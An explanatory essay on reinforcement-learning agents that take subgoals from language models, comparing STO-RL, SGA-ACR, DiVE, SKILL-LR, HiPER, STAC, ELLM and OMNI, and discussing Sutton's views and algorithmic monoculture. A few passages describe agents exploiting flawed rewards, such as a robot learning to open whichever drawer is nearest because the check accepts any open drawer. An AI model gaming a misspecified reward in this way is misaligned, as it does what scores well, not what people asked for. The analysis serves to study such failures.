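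Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, combine the potential-based form with subgoals from a language model. Their agent learns from 1,000 recorded attempts at a task rather than by acting itself. ChatGPT 5.0 receives a description of the task and the map, lists the subgoals in order, and writes a function that assigns each state to a stage k, from 1 for the first subgoal to K for the last. This function serves as the success detector. The potential is

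Φ = −(t/T) · (1/k),

where t is the current step and T the step limit. The potential becomes more negative as time passes, but less so at later stages. With T = 100 and γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 at step 50 earns about 0.25, while one that stays in stage 1 loses about 0.005. Going forward and straight back again costs about 0.01 in total, so there is nothing to gain from a loop. The potential isn't quite 0 at the end of an episode. For successful attempts, the remaining penalty is larger when the agent finishes later, which fits the researchers' aim of favouring short routes.

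In a U-shaped maze, STO-RL succeeded in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 47 per cent for the best of three other methods. In a larger maze, it succeeded in 55 per cent, slightly less than the 58 per cent of a method that imitates the recordings using the same subgoals. STO-RL's attempts were shorter on average, though. None of the three other methods paid a plain bonus for each subgoal, so the results don't show how much the potential-based form contributed.

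Gu and colleagues also tried subgoals from four different language models in the larger maze. Features such as dead ends misled two of the models, but the subgoals were still mostly in the right order and the agents remained competitive. In theory, even a badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with limited data may never find that policy, and a bad potential can make it harder to find. STO-RL cannot correct a wrong subgoal, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation. It also doesn't encourage the agent to take a necessary step that the language model has left out.

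Potential-based rewards also can't replace ELLM's bonuses during pretraining. The agent gets no task reward at that stage, and potential-based rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so no behaviour would be better than any other.

Deriving the extra rewards from a potential offers some protection against false positives. If a test wrongly places a state at a later stage, the agent gains reward on entering that state and loses it on leaving, as long as the program classifies the state the same way both times. This protection covers only the extra rewards. If the reward for the task itself comes from a model such as Robometer, adding a potential does not correct that reward's errors, and the robot has as much reason as before to open the wrong drawer.

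## Can experience correct the model's suggestions?

Deriving extra rewards from a potential function limits the harm that a bad subgoal can do, but it doesn't supply a better subgoal. To find one, a system needs information that the language model didn't get from its training text. This can come from the game's documentation, recordings of people playing, or the results of the agent's own attempts. SayCan's affordance function, which learned from a robot's attempts, was an early correction of this kind, but it could only rerank a fixed list of steps. Several later systems change the suggestions themselves.

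### A plan checked against the game's code

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) presents SGA-ACR, which is meant to prevent subgoals that sound sensible but don't fit the environment. Before training, DeepSeek-V3 receives a description of Crafter from the paper that introduced the game, along with part of the game's source code. The model then lists the subgoals, each with its preconditions and effects. A graph connects each subgoal to the ones that depend on it. For example, the agent must first collect wood and place a table before it can make a wood sword. DeepSeek-V3 also writes a short entry on each kind of thing in the game, with the subgoals related to it.

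During play, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, plans in three roles. As the actor, it proposes several plans based on the graph, a text description of the scene and the entries for the things in view. As the critic, it also receives the preconditions of every subgoal in those plans, ranks the plans, and decides whether the best one needs changes. If so, it writes the final plan as the refiner. The agent, which learns with PPO, receives the resulting plan of three subgoals as an extra input and earns a bonus the first time it reaches each subgoal. A rule-based checker detects when a subgoal is reached by comparing the text descriptions before and after each step.

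The agent's experience affects the plans only through each subgoal's success rate, which is the number of times the agent has reached the subgoal divided by the number of times a plan has included it. If 200 plans included a subgoal and the agent reached it 10 times, its success rate is 5 per cent. The planner gives priority to subgoals with higher rates, so the plans become harder as the agent improves. A low rate can push an impossible subgoal out of the plans, but it could also push out a necessary one that the agent hasn't learned yet. Success rates can't add a missing subgoal to the graph.

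After 5 million steps, SGA-ACR had a Crafter score of 29.6 per cent, compared with 26.8 for AdaRefiner using the same small model. After 1 million steps, the scores were 17.6 and 14.3 per cent, and only SGA-ACR had made any iron tools. Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the system:

| Version of SGA-ACR, after 1 million steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 17.6% |
| Without updated success rates | 16.8% |
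| One model writes the plan, with all the information | 15.4% |
| Without the graph | 14.8% |
| Without the critic | 13.9% |
| Without the graph and the entries | 13.1% |

Without information about the game, the three roles did no better than AdaRefiner. The version without a critic scored lower than a single model, perhaps because the refiner was rewriting plans without feedback on what was wrong with them. Removing the success rates lowered the score by less than a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the correction therefore came from the documents about the game rather than from experience.

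The graph contains nearly everything that hand-written subgoals would. Of its 22 subgoals, 21 are achievements on the list that Crafter uses for scoring, and the other, "sleep", replaces "wake up". Fan and colleagues didn't have to write these subgoals because Crafter's developer had already put them into the code, along with what each one requires. SGA-ACR automates the copying, and its agent ends up with much the same information as the oracle in ELLM's experiments. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on having detailed information in advance. A game's developers can supply that information, but a real setting such as a kitchen has no source code to take it from.

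### Rules from ten recorded games

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling*, take the rules from recordings of people playing. Their system, DiVE, used ten recordings in Crafter and one in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack.

A program first describes the recordings in words. GPT-4o then looks for patterns in single actions and objects, then in subtasks, and finally in the order in which the players reached their goals. From several examples of placing a stone, it can infer that this takes exactly one stone and works only when the player is facing certain kinds of square. The Verifier draws examples from the recordings and discards any rule that fails in any of them or conflicts with an established rule. During play, the Evolver combines the remaining rules with the current scene to suggest tactics, such as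 placing a stone to block a zombie.

A player in Crafter gains nothing by defeating a zombie, but GPT-4o made several kinds of mistake about this. One rule it suggested was that the player gains a health point, which had happened at the same moment for another reason. Other rules had the player gaining wood, which zombies don't provide, or a bone, which doesn't exist in the game. Sun and colleagues suspect that some such errors come from text about Minecraft.

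All the agents in the table below used GPT-4o in Crafter, but their rules came from different sources:

| Source of the rules | Score with the Evolver | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, checked by the Verifier | 35.9% | 21.1% |
| Recordings, unchecked | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| Game manual | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Written by people | – | 34.2% |
| No rules | – | 0.9% |

The Verifier made a large difference. Without it, the Evolver derived its tactics from a mixture of true and false rules, and the tactics didn't help. The complete system earned a game reward of 14.5, about as much as human experts' 14.3, but its score, which gives more weight to rare achievements, was well below their 50.5 per cent.

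Sun and colleagues conclude that the learned rules work about as well as human-written ones, because the agent with learned rules scored 35.9 per cent and the agent with human-written rules scored 34.2 per cent. But only the agent with learned rules used the Evolver. Without it, that agent scored 21.1 per cent, which suggests that the learned rules were less complete or less useful than the human-written ones and that the Evolver's tactics made up for the difference. The 21.1 per cent is uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

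DiVE's lead over SPRING, the agent that takes its rules from a manual, is also hard to judge, because SPRING scored 8.2 per cent when Sun and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, far below its reported 27.3 per cent with GPT-4.

DiVE's Verifier can reject a false rule only if something in the recordings contradicts it. If every recorded player happened to carry a sword when attacking a zombie, the false rule that attacking requires a sword would pass the check. ADAM, the Minecraft agent that tests its guesses, would put the sword away and attack again. DiVE can't run such a test because it learns its rules before its agent starts to play.

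Like the researchers who changed Minecraft's recipes, Sun and colleagues tried a task with an altered rule. In their version of MiniHack, a wand that normally kills monsters instead freezes lava so that the player can walk across it. GPT-4o generated a false rule from the recording, that the wand removes walls, and the Verifier rejected it. But rejecting a false rule doesn't provide the correct one, which an agent needs to cross the lava.

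DiVE's designers need a program that describes the game in words, and people who can play it well enough to record. The players don't have to write down the order of the subgoals, because DiVE extracts it from the recordings. This order stays fixed, and the agent always pursues the first subgoal it hasn't completed. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, a human expert had to write such a sequence but didn't need to be able to play.

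### Training an agent on every proposed plan

A system can also try out the model's suggestions. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) describe SKILL-LR, in which a language model proposes several ways to divide a task into subgoals. The researchers train an agent on each proposal and keep the proposal that yields the highest average total reward per episode.

In DoorKey, a list of three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the exit) gave a higher return and faster learning than a list of five that also included walking to the key and walking to the door. A person reading the two lists could not easily have predicted this, since the agent has to do everything on both. The three-subgoal list is also the one that the programmer of DenseDoorKey wrote by hand.

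SKILL-LR then uses the chosen subgoals to spread the final reward over the agent's moves. An image model identifies the current subgoal, and a reward formula written by the language model converts the situation, the action and the subgoal into a list of numbers, z. A further network, F, predicts the return from these numbers, and each move earns the change in the prediction:

r̂_{t+1} = F(z_{t+1}) − F(z_t)

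For example, if picking up the key raises the predicted return from 0.3 to 0.5, that move earns 0.2. In an eight-by-eight DoorKey room, SKILL-LR learned faster than PPO did with only the task's own reward, but PPO eventually caught up and in some cases ended about 5 per cent higher.

The selection step requires a lot of training because every proposal needs its own runs. Three proposals with four runs each and a million steps per run would take 12 million steps before the main training begins. This is feasible in a grid world but not on a physical robot.

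Using fewer runs makes the choice less reliable. Suppose one list of subgoals gives an average return of 0.80 and another 0.75, and single runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one run each, the worse list scores higher 36 per cent of the time. This falls to 24 per cent with four runs each and to 8 per cent with sixteen.

Even with unlimited runs, the choice is only as good as the return. If no agent ever finishes the task, every proposal has a return of zero and there is no basis for choosing. DoorKey avoids this problem because agents can learn it from the sparse reward alone, but subgoals are least needed in such tasks. If the reward is wrong, the selected plan will be the one that earns the most of it. Selection also can't add a subgoal that is missing from every proposal, such as a wood pickaxe if none of the lists for Crafter included one.

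The designers still had to specify how to recognise each subgoal. To train the image model, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote rules that label each image using the simulator's internal data. The label is "pick up the key" until the agent holds the key, "open the door" until the door is open, and "go to the goal" after that. In one case, when the agent had opened the door and dropped the key, the rules went back to "pick up the key", but the trained model correctly chose "go to the goal". For a harder task with two locked doors, the researchers extended the rules and disabled the drop action so that the agent could carry both keys.

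### Training the model that writes the subgoals

The language model that proposes the subgoals does not change in SGA-ACR, DiVE and SKILL-LR, but in *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train theirs. Their agent is a language model that works in two text-based environments: ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On each turn, the model writes whether it will keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then one action from a list of permitted actions. It gets 10 points for completing the task and no reward for reaching a subgoal.

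The difficulty is deciding how much credit each choice deserves for a success many turns later. HiPER trains a second network to estimate two values. V_high(s) is the return to expect from state s if the model writes a new subgoal there, and V_low(s, o) is the return to expect if it works on subgoal o. In their simplest form, the three kinds of credit are:

- for an action: r + γV′ − V_low(s, o)
- for a subgoal: R + γᵈV_high(s_end) − V_high(s_start)
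- for keeping or switching: (q − β) · (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o_old))

Here r is the reward for the action, and V′ is the value of the next state, which is V_high if the model switches there and V_low otherwise. R is the discounted reward collected while the subgoal was active, d is the number of turns it lasted, and γ is the discount factor. The choice q is 1 for switching subgoals and 0 for keeping the current one, β is the model's probability of switching, and o_old is the subgoal from the previous turn. For actions and subgoals, the full method adds later terms of the same kind with decreasing weights.

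Suppose the task is to put a cool cup in a cabinet, and the expected return at the start is 6. The model writes the subgoal "find a cup", which raises the expected return to 6.5. It then takes three actions. To keep the numbers simple, γ is 1:

| Action | Expected return before | Expected return after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an empty countertop | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Go to a countertop with a cup | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
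| Take the cup | 7.5 | 8.0 | +0.5 |

The subgoal as a whole gets a credit of 8 − 6 = 2, even though the first action was a mistake. With the cup in hand, the model should now switch to a new subgoal. If switching is worth 8, continuing to look for a cup is worth 5, and the model gave switching a probability of 0.6, then switching gets a credit of (1 − 0.6) · (8 − 5) = 1.2 and keeping the old subgoal gets −0.6 · (8 − 5) = −1.8. Training makes choices with positive credit more likely and the others less likely.

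With a model of 7 billion parameters, HiPER completed 97.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 per cent of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which compares the actions that different attempts took in the same state, completed 90.8 and 75.2 per cent. Peng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave the other methods HiPER's prompt:

| Training method, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld tasks completed |
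|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary prompt | 68.2% |
| PPO, HiPER's prompt | 81.3% |
| GiGPO, HiPER's prompt | 91.1% |
| HiPER without a penalty for keeping a subgoal | 76.6% |
| HiPER | 95.3% |

Almost half of HiPER's lead over ordinary PPO came from prompting the model to write down a subgoal. The rest can't all come from the division of credit, because HiPER also penalizes the model for each turn on which it keeps its subgoal. Peng and colleagues added this penalty to keep the model from staying with one subgoal for a whole episode. Without it, HiPER did worse than PPO with the same prompt.

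The penalty may also help by pushing the model to finish sooner, which has little to do with subgoals. At the best setting, it subtracts 0.3 points for each turn the model keeps a subgoal, so 40 such turns would subtract 12 points, more than the reward for completing the task. The model can reduce this loss by switching subgoals more often, but also by taking fewer turns. PPO and GiGPO had no such penalty.

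### How long should a subgoal last?

A model trained in this way can also switch subgoals too often. A subgoal that lasts only one turn doesn't coordinate anything, so the agent might as well choose its actions directly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in smaller models trained with HiPER. By the end of training, the model was dropping a subgoal after a single turn on 55 per cent of all turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop.

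Their method, STAC, changes only the credit for keeping or switching. It subtracts 0.1 if the model switches after one turn, and also if the model keeps a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more. Since the reward stays the same, this doesn't put a price on long episodes as HiPER's penalty does. Early switches fell to 7 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 15 per cent in WebShop, and more tasks succeeded:

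| Tasks completed, average of three runs | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 17.6% |

For this comparison, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues switched off HiPER's penalty, which had raised success from 76.6 to 95.3 per cent in the original experiments. They acknowledge that a well-chosen penalty of that kind might have produced the same gains as STAC. The figures also come from the best point in each training run, and by the end of training, HiPER with the Llama model completed no WebShop tasks.

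The designers chose the eight-turn limit by a rough calculation. An episode has at most 50 turns, and solved ALFWorld tasks had 5.6 stages on average, which leaves about 9 turns per stage. But tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp averaged 3.5 stages, or 14 turns per stage, and those with two objects to move averaged 8.4, or 6 turns per stage, so a single limit can't suit both. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues say that such costs "encode a behavioral prior" and warn that strict ones could suppress quick changes of plan that the agent needs. The designer of STAC still decides roughly how long the agent pursues each subgoal, though not which subgoals it pursues.

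### What is left of the prior

The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 2.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with HiPER's prompt before this training and 95.3 per cent afterwards. The text it had learned from earlier gave it a starting point, and the reward for finished tasks produced most of the improvement. The starting point still matters, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. At 2.9 per cent, a batch of 128 episodes contains about four successes. Fewer can be enough, since Qwen3-0.6B started from 0.3 per cent and still reached 83.3 per cent with HiPER.

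HiPER also has no success detector for subgoals. The model decides when to move on, and it gets credit if the expected return rises. This avoids the errors that arise when captions or judges decide whether an agent has reached a subgoal, but nothing checks whether the wording of a subgoal matches what the agent does. In one published example, the model writes the subgoal "find and cool a cup", keeps it while searching three countertops, and switches as soon as it has taken the cup, before cooling it. The behaviour is sensible, but a person relying on the written subgoal would have misread what the agent was about to do.

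In this kind of training, any error in the final reward affects the subgoals as well as the actions. ALFWorld and WebShop are simulators that can check the result, so their reward is fairly reliable. But suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer, and the final check accepts any open drawer. At first, the model may follow the instruction and write "find the middle drawer". If another drawer is closer, "open the nearest drawer" earns the same reward in fewer turns, so it gets more credit. Over time, training would replace the correct subgoal with the wrong one.

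## Is a model's knowledge a different kind of specification from a designer's?

A designer who writes subgoals for DoorKey contributes both labour, the time spent thinking of the subgoals and coding them, and information about which behaviour is worth trying. With a hand-written list, more information usually takes more labour. A language model separates the two, because the designer may spend only an afternoon on a prompt while the agent still receives goals that rule out most of what it could do. Claims that the designer's work has disappeared are mostly about labour, and claims that it has moved are mostly about information, so both can be true of the same system.

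### Counting the information in ELLM's goals

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of options, so picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Du and colleagues gave their Crafter agent 260 actions, and it earned bonuses for 21 different ones. This narrowing is worth

log₂ 260 − log₂ 21 = log₂(260/21) ≈ 3.6 bits.

An agent that picks at random from the 21 is about 12 times as likely to pick any given one of them as an agent that picks from all 260. Narrowing the 260 to 21 takes about 3.6 bits of information, which someone or something has to supply, however little work the designer does.

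Going from 260 actions to Crafter's own 17 is worth log₂(260/17), or 3.9 bits, which a programmer supplied in the original game. ELLM recovered a similar amount with the help of a language model. Du and colleagues argue that ruling out combinations such as "drink furnace" by hand is unlikely to scale.

Codex and its prompt supplied about 2.3 of the 3.6 bits. Codex suggested 51 different goals, but the agent never earned a bonus for 30 of them, often because the game didn't allow them. Narrowing the 51 goals to the 21 rewarded ones accounts for the remaining log₂(51/21), or 1.3 bits. The split is approximate, since some of the 51, such as placing lava, weren't among the 260 actions. The designers' examples in the prompt also contained 6 of the 21 rewarded actions.

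The figure of 260 overcounts the distinct actions, because six of the 13 verbs, such as "sleep" and the four moves, take no noun. Counting each of these six once and combining the other seven with all 19 nouns gives 139 actions, and log₂(139/21) is only 2.7 bits.

The count also ignores order and context. The four steps to a wood pickaxe (chopping two trees, placing a table and making the pickaxe) can go in 12 orders, two of which work, so specifying a workable order adds log₂(12/2), or 2.6 bits. Whether "drink water" is a good suggestion depends on whether there is water nearby. The count doesn't measure quality either. Any list of 21 actions counts as 3.6 bits, even a useless one, and only 10 of ELLM's 21 were good.

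### One source of goals for many tasks

A programmer could probably write down 21 sensible actions in an hour. That is little work for one game but a lot for a thousand, and some tasks would need an expert. A language model can supply goals for many of them.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method in three environments. An agent practises tasks from a large pool, and a program selects tasks more often when the agent's success rate on them is changing. This excludes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but leaves many trivial ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood after learning to collect six. A language model therefore labels tasks as interesting or boring, and the program multiplies the sampling weight of the boring ones by 0.001. In Crafter, one of the environments, the pool had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed.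 If the agent were progressing equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks, the labels would raise the share of practice on interesting tasks from 14 to 99 per cent.

The second environment was BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and the third was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 made up the tasks and wrote the code to check them. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned, as the median of ten runs:

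| How the program picks tasks | Crafter | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The Crafter figures include boring tasks, so OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall. In Crafter and BabyAI, an oracle the researchers designed did about as well as the language model, so the model replaced knowledge they had and could have written down. The AI2-THOR result is weaker evidence, because the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard to learn.

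Zhang and colleagues still wrote a description of each environment and told the model to aim for "interestingly different" skills or tasks. They expect every version of OMNI to improve as language models do, whereas a hand-written list improves only when someone edits it. But in DLLM, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 made little difference by the end of training.

### Is text a form of built-in knowledge?

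Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues against building human knowledge into AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that use growing computing power win in the end. Many chess researchers, for example, had tried to program an understanding of the game's structure, but the system that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. He describes similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off.

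A hand-written subgoal list is clearly built-in knowledge in this sense. A language model is harder to classify. It learns its facts about keys and doors through a general method that benefits from more computation, so no one has to program them. But Sutton also wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and text about Minecraft consists largely of what players have discovered.

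In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that text gives a model a good prior, so that it gets some answers right and has something to learn from. Sutton objected that a prior must be a belief about something that experience can confirm or refute, and that predicting text provides no such test. He agreed that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful, but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into it.

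On Sutton's argument, text written by people counts as human knowledge, but his objection applies more to ELLM than to HiPER. HiPER rewards finished tasks, which provides the test he asks for, and training with that reward raised a weak starting point learned from text to a high success rate, much as Patel's view would predict. During ELLM's pretraining, the agent earns its bonus for doing what the language model suggests, so no result in the game can show that a suggestion was pointless.

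### What the designers say about the origin of the goals

The people who build these systems openly say that the models' knowledge comes from humans. Du and colleagues hope that ELLM will lead to better ways of bringing "human background knowledge" into reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have already absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, because people naturally write about what interests or bores them.

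Colas and colleagues, who built LMA3, call the language model an "imperfect model of human cultural transmission". They reason that agents should learn from others which goals are worth pursuing, as people do. But current agents need far too many attempts for a person to teach them in real time, so a language model replaces the human teachers. All three descriptions support the view that the specification has moved, because they trace the model's usefulness to the people who wrote its training text.

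LMA3 also shows how little a designer needs to write to redirect that knowledge. Its prompt contains 11 example goals, which take minutes to write, although Colas and colleagues say that the agent requires no human or engineer input. One version used simple examples, such as slicing a bell pepper, and another used more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time or finding a place with a view of both the laundry room and the backyard. The elaborate examples made the agent's thousands of goals more varied, and more of them combined several actions. Its competence at ordinary tasks hardly changed. On 69 goals that the researchers had chosen, both versions scored 98 or 99 per cent after an exact test had picked out the right action sequences from the agent's memory.

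### Reading and correcting the goals

Anyone can read the three subgoals of DenseDoorKey before training starts, but a language model contains no such list. Researchers have to give it a scene and read the answer, which depends on the scene and the wording of the prompt. LMA3 produced about 9,000 goal descriptions, which would take 25 hours to read at ten seconds each. ELLM's yes-or-no questions are easier to inspect, because a person could print all the answers and check them before the robot moves anything.

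A programmer can correct a hand-written list by changing one line, but no such edit was possible when Codex failed to suggest a wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues list four possible remedies: adding a reward for novelty, telling the model what the agent has achieved so far, putting knowledge of the game into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on data from the task. With a novelty reward, the agent might come across the pickaxe by chance. The other three might lead the model to suggest it, but could also change its other answers. This happened when a new prompt for Crafter produced many more impossible goals.

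Putting the missing goal directly into the program that awards the bonuses is more reliable, but the designer has to notice that the goal is missing and then write it by hand. Blocking bad goals is easier. Du and colleagues propose filtering out harmful suggestions or restricting the model to a carefully chosen set of goals.

### Who answers for a bad goal?

If a hand-written subgoal causes damage, the person who wrote it can explain why it was there. If a language model proposed the subgoal, those who might answer for it are the people who wrote the training text, the company that trained the model, and the designers who chose the model and wrote the prompt. Du and colleagues warn about biased suggestions but don't say who should be responsible for them.

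It makes little sense to hold the writers responsible, since they were describing a game or a kitchen, not instructing a robot. The company can test for general faults, but it can't foresee every household in which a robot will use its model. The designers know the task and can test the suggestions, so it still seems reasonable to hold them responsible, though they may not be able to explain why the model made a particular suggestion.

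### Errors that everyone shares

Two programmers who write subgoals for the same game will probably forget different ones, but two teams that use the same model and similar prompts may well omit the same ones. Suppose ten teams each have a programmer with a 20 per cent chance of forgetting the pickaxe, independently of the others. If the teams use a model instead, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it omits the pickaxe for all ten, and that otherwise it omits it for none. On average, two teams will lack the pickaxe with the programmers and one with the model. But the chance that all ten teams lack it is about one in ten million with the programmers and 10 per cent with the model.

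Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm a monoculture, after the practice of growing only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even in normal conditions, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

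Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluators rank them correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 63 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the ranking is random. With these invented numbers, a firm's average gain is:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.60 | 6.56 |
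| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.72 | 6.58 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.58, less than the 6.60 it had at the start. When the algorithm's ranking is wrong, the second firm must choose from the same faulty list, whereas separate evaluators might have spotted a good candidate the first firm missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, evaluators of any accuracy can be replaced by some more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off in this way.

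The loss in this example is very small, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to subgoals because agents in separate games don't compete for them. One agent making a pickaxe doesn't stop another from making one. A closer parallel is a group of agents that should explore different things but get similar goals from the same model.

Later work on hiring is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms can share a system that combines many algorithms. In its comparison, such a system did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did worst.

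With language models, though, another company's model may not make independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as possible reasons.

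These correlations don't prove that the models share a source of error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, for example because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each get 70 per cent of questions right. If all the questions are equally hard, both models will be right or both wrong on 58 per cent of them (0.7² + 0.3²). If each model instead gets 95 per cent of an easy half right and 45 per cent of a hard half, this rises to about 70 per cent, although the models are still unrelated. Likewise, almost all forecasters will err in the same direction when an event is surprising. The correlations also come from forecasts rather than subgoals, and only from models that are no longer current.

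### How each side can reply

Those who see language models as real progress can reply that a designer's knowledge also comes from other people. The programmer of DenseDoorKey didn't discover that keys open doors. If every subgoal list contains borrowed knowledge, how much work the next task requires matters more than where the knowledge came from. Shared errors can also be easier to find and fix. Once one team notices that a model omits the pickaxe, the others can check for the same gap, and a correction in the next version of the model can reach all of them. If ten programmers had ten different gaps, each gap would have to be found separately.

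Those who think the work has moved can accept this but point out that a programmer who writes "key, door, exit" passes on knowledge and also decides that these three things matter in this room. When goals come straight from a model, nobody has made that decision, so someone needs to check whether the goals fit the task. This check is quick in Crafter, which has a list of achievements, but slower in a private home, where nobody has written down what the residents want.
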